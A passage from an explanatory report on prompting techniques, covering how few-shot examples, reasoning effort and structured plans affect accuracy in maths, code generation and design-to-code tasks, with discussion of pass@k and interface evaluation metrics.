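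When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer in each reply, the prompt without examples outperformed all the others on GSM8K. Examples had seemed to help at first because widely used testing software took the last number in a reply as the answer. If a reply boxed the correct answer, 42, and then remarked that this was 6 more than last week, the software would read 6. Models that had seen examples ended their replies in the expected way and avoided this error.

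They then replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Under the original scoring, accuracy fell as they replaced more, and it returned to the level of the prompt without examples once they also replaced the closing phrase "So the answer is". We would expect this if the examples mostly taught the models to end with that phrase. With corrected scoring, replacing half the words in the examples usually did little harm, least of all to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

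Selecting examples more carefully or using better ones helped little. Several methods of picking eight examples for each question mostly matched the prompt without examples or did worse. In tests with different numbers of examples, when a selection method did better, the margin was around 0.2%. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better as examples than the traditional ones, but only occasionally beat using no examples.

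Older and weaker models, including Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, still gained from worked examples under corrected scoring, presumably because the examples supplied steps that these models couldn't produce themselves. The older advice was therefore sound for the models of its time. These results cover only mathematics, where the question fully determines the answer, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as operator induction or private category codes, where the rule is available only in the examples.

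### How examples mislead reasoning models

The models in that study were not reasoning models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that worked examples made reasoning models perform worse. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each test question, they retrieved similar problems with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and put them in the prompt.

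Every model did worse with examples than without them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%. The quality of the example solutions can't easily explain these drops, and neither can unfamiliarity, since two of the models had trained on solutions in exactly this style.

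Wang, Liang and colleagues describe two mechanisms. In one, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. One test question was about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example also used the digits 1 to 8, but it asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The model copied this step and concluded that the digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in even positions.

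This case is less damning than the researchers suggest. The copied claim is true, because the eight digits add up to 36 and divisibility by 11 forces both sums to be 18. The model's mistake was copying it from a different problem instead of deriving it from the divisibility rule.

Their other mechanism, a failure to transfer strategy, has a clearer illustration. An example problem forbade choosing certain neighbours together, and its solution began by listing all adjacent pairs. The test question involved a row of 16 chairs in which no occupied chair could have both neighbouring chairs occupied. Listing the neighbours would have shown that this rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row. The model skipped that step and applied the example's much stricter rule, forbidding any two adjacent chairs from being occupied.

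In one partial remedy, the model reasons with the examples in its prompt, software removes them, and the model then answers from the question and its own reasoning. This recovered some of the loss but still did worse than using no examples.

The full remedy, called Insight-to-Solve or I2S, has the model process the example before using it:

1. The model compares the example problem with the new one and writes down what they share and where they differ.
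2. It reads the example's solution in the light of that comparison and extracts only the methods that carry over.
3. It solves the new problem from those notes, without seeing the example's solution.

An extended version, I2S+, then has the model suggest, check and apply corrections to its reasoning. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. The voting columns show accuracy when the model answered 3 or 32 times without examples and its most common answer counted.

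| Model | Direct | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.00 | 48.00 | 46.66 | 51.33 | 52.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.00 | 54.00 | 51.33 | 60.00 | 62.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.96 | 41.32 | 39.33 | 42.65 | 44.66 |

I2S made the examples help rather than hurt, and it also raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 48%. But the contest has only 30 problems, so a gain of six points is fewer than two problems. Voting without examples did almost as well as I2S and slightly better than I2S+, so much of the benefit may come from the extra computation. A team that can make several calls per input could get most of the benefit from voting, which is simpler to build.

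### What newer models do with examples

More recent tests suggest that a few short examples in a prompt harm strong models only slightly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5 judge which of two research ideas would do better.

| Reasoning effort | No examples, % correct | Three examples, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65 | 57.89 |
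| Medium | 59.61 | 59.03 |
| High | 61.10 | 60.41 |

The examples changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, while raising effort from low to high without examples added about three and a half points. The study used the same three examples for every question, so the result doesn't show how well-chosen examples could affect accuracy.

Examples can still help a lot when they carry information that the instruction leaves out. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), fruit names stood for points on a hidden map, and the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given point. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. It had reasoning switched off and could write at most 16 tokens, so the study doesn't show whether it would have needed the examples with reasoning on.

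Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, offer an explanation of when a written instruction can replace examples. They express an instruction's value as a number of examples. If a model with the instruction and n examples makes the same average error as it would with n\* examples alone, then:

value of the instruction = n\* − n

This result comes from an artificial task, predicting numbers from a hidden linear rule with d coefficients, where the instruction gives an approximate value for each coefficient. If little else is known about the rule, a trustworthy instruction is worth about c + d + 1 examples to an ideal predictor. Here c measures the instruction's precision and equals 100 if the instruction is accurate to within about 0.1. With five coefficients, such an instruction is worth about 106 examples.

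The instruction is worth much less if it might be wrong. With a one-in-ten chance that it belongs to a different task, it is worth only 4.7 examples, and making it more precise barely helps. Once the predictor has also seen 100 examples, the instruction's value rises back to 83.5, because the examples show whether it applies.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave language models such instructions. Without reasoning, every model made far less use of a very precise instruction than the ideal predictor did, but with reasoning on, most came close. This better use of the instruction may partly explain why examples matter less to reasoning models. The warning about wrong instructions probably also applies to invoice prompts, even though they are not linear rules. If a supplier has changed its layout since someone wrote the instruction, a few recent examples may allow the model to detect the change.

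### Reasoning effort in place of a prompt

In reasoning models, prompt wording has become a weaker control than the reasoning-effort setting. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, and recommends lowering the effort level instead. Thinking is always on in that model and in several other recent Claude models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 models don't support a temperature setting, so developers can no longer use it to reduce variation between runs.

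*PointerBench* (2026) tested how effort affects models' ability to find the right element in a screenshot. The scores are averages over 1,500 examples.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 81.8 | 83.2 |

Both GPT models improved a great deal with low reasoning effort and little more with medium. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse at low effort, which corrected 22 of its answers but made 49 right ones wrong, and improved at medium. Older non-reasoning models, by contrast, did worse when a prompt asked them to reason before locating an object. The models and tests differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that a team shouldn't assume reasoning hurts a perception task just because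 step-by-step prompts once did.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 warns that more reasoning effort can lead to overthinking and needless searching when instructions conflict or the model has no clear stopping point. It recommends raising effort only when a team's own tests show a measurable gain. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests starting new applications at medium effort.

Effort also costs money, because Anthropic bills thinking as output even when the developer never sees it. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, 2,000 tokens of thinking cost 10 cents. Image examples can cost more. At the model's input price, 100,000 tokens of them cost $1, or 10 cents on later requests that reuse a stored copy.

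### How far the makers' advice differs

Model makers' general guides seem to contradict each other about examples. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends that developers "always include few-shot examples" and says clear examples can replace the instructions. Anthropic calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer format, tone and structure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide tells developers to start with the smallest prompt that works, and its GPT-6.2 guide offers sample instructions but no advice on worked examples.

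Most of the contradiction disappears once format is separated from problem solving.

| Maker | To fix the format | To solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Examples in every prompt | General instructions first, explicit steps if the result falls short |
| Anthropic | Examples, or structured outputs for a fixed schema | General instructions, with examples that show a method |
| OpenAI | Structured Outputs | A stated outcome, with steps only if the exact path matters |

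For problem solving, the three largely agree. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* also recommends starting from the preferred outcome and adding steps only if needed. Anthropic says that a prompt like "think thoroughly" often works better than a handwritten step-by-step plan, and it keeps the traditional chain-of-thought prompt as a fallback when thinking is off.

For format, they differ mainly on which tool to use. Structured outputs make the reply follow a schema, which defines the fields and the type of value in each. A schema can require the total to be a number, which prevents "€1.149,50", but it can't specify whether the total should include tax. That still takes an instruction or an example, so structured outputs replace only part of what examples do.

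Google and Anthropic both say that examples can improve accuracy as well as format, even when the model thinks first. Neither guide gives figures, and the claim conflicts with the results from mathematics, though not with those from tasks where only the examples reveal the rule. In 2025 Anthropic suggested writing out sample thinking for Claude to imitate, but acknowledged that letting the model think freely might work better. It now recommends presenting each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. This is closer to I2S, which also gives the model a method without the full solution.

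Google's pages give somewhat different advice, and the one written for its cloud customers is the safer guide. That page, *Include few-shot examples*, says that developers should always accompany examples with clear instructions, because a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. Google's more sweeping page advises care with "math and logic problems", which suggests that parts of it date from before reasoning models.

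### Requests to see the reasoning

Old chain-of-thought prompts can now trigger a refusal. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction", which Anthropic applies to requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the text of its reply. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the target slightly differently, as attempts to extract the summary of the model's thinking. The category also applies to Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*.

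A prompt that says "write out your full reasoning, then give the total" comes close to the first description. "Think step by step" seems less likely to trigger a refusal because it asks the model to think without explicitly asking it to show anything. Neither description makes clear whether it would, though. For models that decline such prompts, Anthropic advises developers to rely on built-in thinking.

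A refusal counts as a failure when a team measures reliability, but it is easy to miss. The reply arrives with "refusal" as its stop reason, and a program that looks only for a total may record a blank field. After a refusal, the program can send the request to another model. Anthropic charges for requests in this category even if the model refuses before producing any output.

Teams that want output they can check against the page can instead request answer fields for the line items, the tax and the exact words printed beside the total. These fields describe the invoice, not the model's thinking, so they should fall outside the category.

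## Do these prompts make generated code more correct, and how is that measured?

Generated code is easier to check than a total read from a photograph, because software can run it. A test calls the program with a known input and compares the result with the correct one. For a function that adds up invoice lines, a test might pass in 100.00 and 21.00 and check that the result is 121.00. Most studies of code generation count a program as correct only if it passes every test for its task.

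### Counting the programs that pass

The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. It is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) traces the measure to a 2019 study, and its usual estimation method to the 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

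Suppose a model writes n programs for one task and c of them pass. If someone draws k of the n programs at random, the draw contains no working program only when all k come from the n − c that failed. The estimate is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 4 of 10 programs are correct and k = 3, there are 120 possible draws, 20 of which contain only incorrect programs. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 20/120, or 0.83. Only 4 draws consist entirely of correct programs, so the repeat-success rate is 4/120, or 0.03.

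A shortcut is to calculate 1 − 0.6³ from the observed success rate of 40%, which gives 0.78. This estimate is too low on average because it allows the same failed program to be picked twice in one draw.

A pass@3 of 0.83 is useful to a team that can tell which of the three programs works, for instance by running its own tests. A product that writes a new database query for each customer and runs it unchecked can't select a working one, so its developers need pass@1 and the repeat-success rate. Pass@k is easy to confuse with the repeat-success rate. Khojah and colleagues describe pass@k as the likelihood of drawing k passing functions, which is the repeat-success rate. The error doesn't affect their results, because they report only k = 1, where the two measures are equal.

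Extra attempts help some models much more than others. Rudyk and colleagues ran five kinds of prompt three times each at a low temperature. Across all prompts, GPT-4o solved 43.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 44.5% within three, while the small Qwen2.5 7B went from 36.4% to 42.4%. When GPT-4o failed a task on the first attempt, it nearly always failed the next two as well.

### What the tests miss

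Code can pass its tests and still be of poor quality. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 62% of code generated by GPT-4 misused library functions. A common fault was creating a file without handling the case where it already exists. Such code does what the user asked but crashes in real use. Deaconu and colleagues therefore scored code on quality, maintainability and security as well as on tests. They found that prompts stressing urgency were associated with lower correctness and security.

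Passing tests is also weak evidence that new code suits the project around it. A function may return the right values but duplicate one that already exists, or ignore the project's conventions. Some newer benchmarks try to measure this fit. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the shared code.

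Benchmarks also become less reliable when models have seen their problems in training, because a good score may then partly reflect memory. This is known as contamination. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

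HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, leaves strong models little room to improve. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 95.73% of it with no special prompting and 96.34% with a written plan, a difference of one problem. Scores can also bunch together well below 100%. On MBPP, a set of entry-level Python tasks, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.20% and GPT-5 scored 58.00%. GPT-5 is a much better programmer, so the remaining failures may come from unclear task descriptions or faulty tests. A prompt can't show much benefit on a benchmark that barely separates these two models.

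### Examples that say what the function should do

Khojah and colleagues built a dataset called CodePromptEval to test prompts on more realistic work. It contains 7,072 prompts, 32 for each of 221 Python functions taken from open-source projects. The prompts could include examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, the function's signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a list of available packages, and a persona (an instruction to act as a developer who writes clean code).

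One task was to convert nanoseconds to a time in a fixed format. The function signature shows two inputs, a number of nanoseconds and an optional time zone. One of the task's two examples gives the output 01:15:23+01:00 for the inputs 4523 and 3600. This example shows the model the order of the inputs and the exact format of the output, neither of which is in the description.

GPT-4o's results show how much each kind of prompt helped:

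| Prompt | Pass@1, % |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with a request for step-by-step reasoning | 47.1 |
| Zero-shot | 47.5 |
| Two examples | 51.7 |
| Two examples and the signature | 57.5 |

The last of these was the best of all 32 combinations, and the first was the worst. The researchers also tested Llama 3 70B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small, and ran each prompt three times. The signature improved correctness in all three models. The examples improved it in GPT-4o and Llama, but not clearly in Mistral. Step-by-step reasoning, the persona and the package list had no statistically significant effect in any model.

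The failures help explain these results. Without a signature, the models often misjudged how many inputs a function took or in what order. When the researchers checked 40 failed functions by hand, they found that examples had mostly helped where the description left out unusual cases or the format of inputs and outputs. A request to think step by step supplies none of this information. The package list could also mislead the models, which sometimes invented functions for packages they didn't know.

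In most few-shot prompts for code, each example is another programming task with its finished program. Khojah and colleagues considered that impractical for users, so they gave sample inputs and outputs for the function they wanted. Their result is good evidence for specifying a function by example, but not for including solved tasks.

Examples written by hand can also contain mistakes. The task refers to nanoseconds, but the number 4,523 matches the stated output only if it is a count of seconds. When Rudyk and colleagues reused the dataset, they removed three tasks because the examples in them gave wrong information or didn't state an input and an output.

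Better test results did not mean tidier code. Khojah and colleagues ran Pylint, a program that checks for faults of style and structure, on the functions that had passed. Of those GPT-4o wrote from few-shot prompts, 71% lacked a description of what they do, compared with 22% when the prompt combined step-by-step reasoning, the persona and the package list. The persona included an explicit request for clean code, which may explain much of the difference, but the researchers also associate step-by-step reasoning with fewer such faults.

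### Solved tasks as examples

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, did use solved tasks, putting three descriptions with their finished programs in each few-shot prompt. One version always used the same three examples. In the other, software retrieved the three with descriptions most similar to the test task's from a pool of 100,000 per language. The test tasks were 230 in Java and 230 in Python from CoderEval, the benchmark Khojah and colleagues also used.

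The table shows pass@1 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. For the middle column, the prompt also included an instruction to keep strictly to the stated signature, inputs and output type.

| Examples | Java, basic instruction | Java, with the signature rule | Python, basic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.57 | 42.17 | 20.87 |
| Three fixed | 14.35 | 20.43 | 22.17 |
| Three retrieved | 26.09 | 36.96 | 20.87 |

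In Java, the fixed examples reduced the number of correct answers by nearly two-thirds. Retrieved examples caused a smaller drop, most of which disappeared when the signature rule was added. Part of the problem was therefore probably that the model copied the form of the examples' inputs and outputs instead of keeping to the form it had been given. In Python, the examples made little difference. At a higher temperature, the best Java result, 44.78%, came from combining retrieved examples with the longest set of rules, but the same rules without examples gave 42.61%.

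*Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 prompting techniques on ten software tasks with four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini. No technique was best on every task, but retrieving the most similar solved cases and adding them to the prompt did best on several. On writing assertions, the statements in a test that check a result, this technique scored 65.44, compared with 25.24 for a plain instruction. On translating code between languages, it scored 42.08, compared with 30.19.

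The weakness of this comparison is that the researchers scored generated code and text by how closely they resembled a reference answer, and didn't run the code. If the reference adds up invoice lines in a loop, a correct program that calls Python's built-in sum function would resemble it less than a faulty copy of the loop that skips the first invoice line. Similar examples from the same dataset show the model what the reference answers look like, so they can raise this score without making the code work better.

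Khojah and colleagues found that Llama 3 passed about half of their tasks, but its code's average similarity to the human-written versions was no higher than 16.8% with any prompt.

In the 14-technique study, the top scores for code generation differed little. The best technique, which produces several answers and has the model pick the most consistent, scored 24.44, and the plain instruction scored 23.18. The worst technique is unclear because one table lists retrieved examples and another lists a method that explores several branches of reasoning. The study is a poor guide to which prompts produce correct programs.

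### The same prompts on newer models

Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of the CodePromptEval experiment to see whether the effects persist as models improve. They compared an older and a newer model from each of three families. They tested the zero-shot, few-shot and step-by-step prompts, and added contrastive examples, which show the model both correct and wrong reasoning.

Each contrastive prompt had two correct worked explanations and two wrong ones. Software made each wrong explanation by shuffling the variables, numbers and function names in a correct one. For a function that subtracts a discount from a price, for instance, the wrong explanation might subtract the price from the discount. The prompt labelled the wrong explanations as wrong and included a request for step-by-step reasoning.

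In the first run, GPT-4o solved 84 of 195 tasks with the zero-shot prompt, 88 with examples, 82 with step-by-step reasoning and 89 with contrastive examples. The next table gives the average number solved over three runs.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Step by step | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
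| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 |

Few-shot examples helped GPT-3.5 solve about eight more tasks and GPT-4o about two more, so the gain shrank but stayed positive. The researchers conclude that prompting techniques "age" differently in each model family, and that for newer GPT models the gains shrink or even turn negative. But the negative few-shot figures they report for GPT-4o are the difference between the two models' gains, so they don't mean that examples made GPT-4o worse.

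The claim that Qwen models keep benefiting also calls for caution. Examples made Qwen2 worse and helped Qwen2.5 with fewer than two tasks, which could easily be chance. Contrastive examples helped Qwen2.5 more. Comparing the two Mistral models mixes the effects of version and size, because the newer model is also about 18 times larger.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 did best with contrastive examples, which include both correct and wrong explanations, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better with ordinary examples. The study didn't test a prompt with only the correct explanations, so it's unclear whether the wrong ones helped. On its own, a request for step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral 7B, the model that did worst without special prompting.

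Both teams tested GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks, and it scored about 6.5 points lower in the replication than in the original study. With few-shot prompts, its score fell from 51.6% to 43.6%. These differences matter when comparing published scores because they are larger than the gain from using few-shot instead of zero-shot prompts, which was 3.9 points in the original study and 1.3 points in the replication.

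Nobody has identified the cause. Rudyk and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens and used the model through a different service, and either change might matter, though they excluded the tasks where a reply broke off or contained no usable code. A team that compares a zero-shot score from one paper with a few-shot score from another could easily mistake a difference in set-up for the effect of the prompt.

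### Plans written by another model

A bare request to think step by step leaves the model to decide what kind of steps to write. Structured chain of thought instead asks for the building blocks of a program: steps in order, choices and loops. For the invoice function, such a plan might read:

> Input: a list of invoice lines. Output: the total.
> 1. Start with a total of zero.
> 2. For each line, subtract the amount if it is a discount, and otherwise add it.
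> 3. Return the total.

Jin, Li and colleagues compared this template with a freer plan that splits the problem into smaller parts, and with "Let's think step by step". They tested the prompts with six models and six sets of Python problems. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Direct | Bare request | Free plan | Structured template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.59 | 44.65 | 49.83 | 49.90 |
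| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.74 | 46.48 | 55.20 | 55.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.79 | 55.05 | 58.47 | 56.24 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.89 | 52.33 | 59.98 | 58.20 |
| GPT-5 | 59.84 | 59.14 | 61.08 | 60.05 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.02 | 54.27 | 61.63 | 60.07 |

The study's scores on individual benchmarks show that the bare request did slightly better than direct answers with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and GPT-3.5, and worse with the other four models. The study reports that it did worse with all six, but the published averages for the two prompts are swapped for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and GPT-3.5.

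The researchers blame the losses on faulty reasoning, but formatting may have contributed. Both Qwen3 models fell from 31.76% to 14.19% on BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, and both fell to 85.98% on HumanEval. Identical scores on two benchmarks would be odd for models of such different sizes if reasoning were the cause, but a shared fault in how the software extracted their code could explain them.

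The headline figure is a 5 to 12% average improvement in pass@1 from structured methods. In the table, free plans beat direct answers by an average of about four percentage points (roughly 7% of the original score), and the template beats them by about three (roughly 5%). The gains were larger in a separate test with 12 programming languages, at about six points for free plans and five for the template.

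GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans, with the help of three worked examples, and the other models turned them into code. GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval rose from 68.29% to 89.02% when it was given GPT-5-Mini's free plans. But a plan from a strong model can contain most of the solution, so this gain doesn't show that planning helps a model write better code on its own.

Two other results support the view that the planner's ability matters. GPT-5, which had the least to gain from a smaller model of its own generation, improved by only 0.2 to 1.2 points in Python and lost 1.5 to 2 points across the 12 languages. Direct answers averaged 71.94% across the languages. The average rose to 76.67% when GPT-5-Mini filled in the template, but fell to 69.17% when a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model did. GPT-5-Mini's plans were also more than twice as long as the other model's, so they may have helped by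 giving more detail.

GPT-5's results on one benchmark suggest that this explanation is incomplete. On MHPP, a set of 210 harder problems, free plans raised its score from 57.14% to 68.10%. The planner was presumably the weaker model, so GPT-5 must have benefited from having a plan at all. Even the bare request raised its score to 61.43%. On the entry-level MBPP tasks, however, the plans lowered GPT-5's score by about two points.

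Jin, Li and colleagues didn't have each model write its own structured plan, which would have settled the matter, and they didn't report how many problems GPT-5-Mini could solve alone. If it could solve most of them, a team would do better to let it write the code. The results do support using strong models as planners to save tokens. A plan took 200 to 700 tokens, while full reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 took 2,000 to 7,000 and raised the average score by only about one point more than a free plan did.

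When a team has tests, feeding the results back to the model may help more than any plan. In *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, a survey of published results, Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) found that methods that run a program and return its errors to the model tended to beat those that only ask for reasoning. They compared scores from different papers with different set-ups, so small differences mean little, as GPT-4o's 6.5-point drop shows. They also found that structured templates tended to beat free plans, whereas Jin, Li and colleagues found free plans slightly ahead.

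### Programs from diagrams and charts

These comparisons gave the models only text, even though GPT-4o and GPT-5 can also read images. They show how prompts affect multimodal models when they write code from a text description, but not when the specification is a drawing, a case that far fewer studies cover.

In *Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs*, Toi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on beginners' problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. Adding a complete flowchart to the problem raised accuracy from 74.93% to 85.11%. However, software had drawn each flowchart from a correct solution, so it contained the answer. Toi and colleagues acknowledge this leak, and they had no flowcharts made by people for these problems.

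Their simplified flowcharts are closer to what a developer might sketch before writing the code. The simplest version, which hid nearly everything, did slightly worse than the text alone. For two more detailed versions, they also added worked examples to the prompt, each with a similar problem, its flowchart and its finished program.

| Flowchart | No examples, % correct | One example | Two examples |
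|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 75.09 | 81.91 | 79.50 |
| More detailed | 83.13 | 83.79 | 84.41 |

One example helped a lot when the flowchart was only an outline, but examples added little when it was detailed. That makes sense if examples and detailed flowcharts supply the same missing information about how to solve the problem. The effect of a second example is less certain. These averages give four difficulty levels equal weight, although the easiest had only 10 of the 132 problems. If every problem counts equally, the outline scores become roughly 74% with no examples, 80% with one and 75% with two, so the gain from two examples nearly disappears.

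The study didn't test examples without flowcharts, so it can't show whether its examples helped GPT-4o read the diagram or just write the program. It also didn't test step-by-step prompts, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

When a model has to write a program that redraws a chart, checking that the program runs without an error is a very weak test of success. *From Charts to Code* (2025) reports that 99.07% of GPT-5.2's programs ran, but their charts scored only 35.40 for how well they matched the originals. Gemini 3 Pro's programs ran equally often, and their charts scored 32.85. Both models' code scored above 70, so even comparing the code missed much of what was wrong with the charts. Web pages and other interfaces are difficult to evaluate for the same reason, because a person or an automated evaluator has to judge how they look.

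Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Iterative Refinement for Chart-to-Code Generation via Structured Instruction*, argue that asking for the code directly combines two tasks, understanding the chart and translating it into code. Their method, ChartIR, first uses structured instructions to describe the chart's visual features in words. The model then writes a program and refines it in further rounds. A developer can copy the description step in an ordinary prompt by asking for the chart's type, axes, colours and data values before the code. But because ChartIR also refines the program, better results from the whole method wouldn't show that the description alone helps.

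## Do these prompts make generated interfaces better, and how is that measured?

Design-to-code means producing working interface code from a screenshot, sketch or design file. For a web page, that code is usually HTML, which holds the content, and CSS, which controls its appearance. Developers often write both through a framework such as React. In *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims, reconstruction and execution. Reconstruction means that the page looks like the picture when a browser renders (displays) the code. Execution means that the running page does what the picture implies, such as opening a menu when someone clicks on it. A redrawn chart only has to look right, but a web page usually has to meet both aims, and other developers have to be able to change its code later.

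### What the scores measure

Most scores compare a screenshot of the generated page with the target picture. The simplest, mean absolute error, is the average difference between corresponding pixels. SSIM compares the structure of the two images. CLIP similarity uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers describing roughly what it shows, then measures how close the two lists are.

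These scores cover the whole image and don't show which part of a page is wrong. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, therefore added scores for individual parts. Their software finds the blocks of text in both screenshots, pairs blocks with similar wording, and calculates four values:

- Block-match is the area of the paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks, counting both screenshots.
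- Text is twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by their total number of characters.
- Position is 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the centres of two paired blocks, whichever is larger, as a fraction of the page.
- Colour measures how similar the text colours look to the human eye.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a typical failure with a page that is missing its Buy button, so nobody can buy anything. Such a page can still get nearly full marks. If the button made up 1% of the area of the blocks and everything else is perfect, block-match is (99 + 99) / (99 + 99 + 1), or 99.5%. The other three scores stay at 100% because they cover only blocks that have a match.

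Code that doesn't run produces no screenshot at all, so many benchmarks also report the share of pages that compile or render. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *1D-Bench*, combine this share with appearance:

final score = average similarity of the pages that render × share of pages that render

Interaction tests check what happens when someone uses the page. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) analyses the first action that fails in a sequence, because later failures often follow from it. Most first failures were clicks, partly because most steps were clicks, but typing and scrolling failed too. In one case from *Interaction2Code* (2024), the original page showed extra input boxes after a click on "I'm donating on behalf of a company". The generated page showed them only after a click on something else, a fault that wouldn't be visible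 in a screenshot of the opening screen.

Other scores measure the code itself, such as how often it uses components, which are pieces of interface code that developers write once and reuse. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *DesignBench* that nine models, on average, used components in only 0.24% of React pages, 5% of Vue pages and 19% of Angular pages. On a news page, one model wrote out the full code for every item in a list instead of writing it once and looping, so anyone restyling the list has to edit every copy.

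Accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use the page, gets much less attention. The closest measure in the main benchmarks is the share of HTML elements whose names describe their role, such as "header" or "article". Screen readers, which read pages aloud, rely on such names. But a page can have all the right names and still be impossible to operate with a keyboard.

### A page that looks right and fails review

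*FIGMA2CODE* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a snippet in which Grok 4 placed a bar near the top of a page with fixed coordinates. The bar starts 20 pixels from the left and 56 from the top, and is 335 pixels wide and 44 high. If the design is for a phone screen 375 pixels wide, the bar has a 20-pixel margin on each side, as the designer intended. If the rest of the page is equally exact, every visual score is perfect.

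A customer then opens the page on a phone 320 pixels wide. The bar still ends at pixel 355, so its last 35 pixels are off the screen, perhaps along with the menu button. On a laptop 1,440 pixels wide, the bar covers less than a quarter of the width. If a translator replaces a short label with a longer one, the text may run into the next item, whose position is fixed. A developer would reject this code and ask for a bar that fills the available width with a 20-pixel margin. The two versions look identical at 375 pixels, so comparing screenshots at that width would not reveal the difference.

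Gui and colleagues measured this problem on 213 designs from Figma, a widely used design program. They gave ten models a picture of each design and its data file, which lists every element with its coordinates, colours and text. The prompt asked for code that adapts to different screens and is easy to maintain. The table shows five of the models. Similarity is a score like CLIP's, computed with a different network, and arbitrary values are sizes and colours that the model wrote as raw numbers instead of using standard settings.

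| Model | Similarity to design | Fixed positions, % | Arbitrary values, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.841 | 14.35 | 37.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.811 | 10.51 | 25.46 |
| Grok 4 | 0.800 | 31.09 | 49.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.741 | 2.94 | 2.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.618 | 1.42 | 0.87 |

The models that matched the design most closely tended to write the most rigid code. An ordinary converter, which translates design files by preset rules, was the most extreme case. It had the lowest pixel error of any method in the study, and 58% of the positions in its code were fixed.

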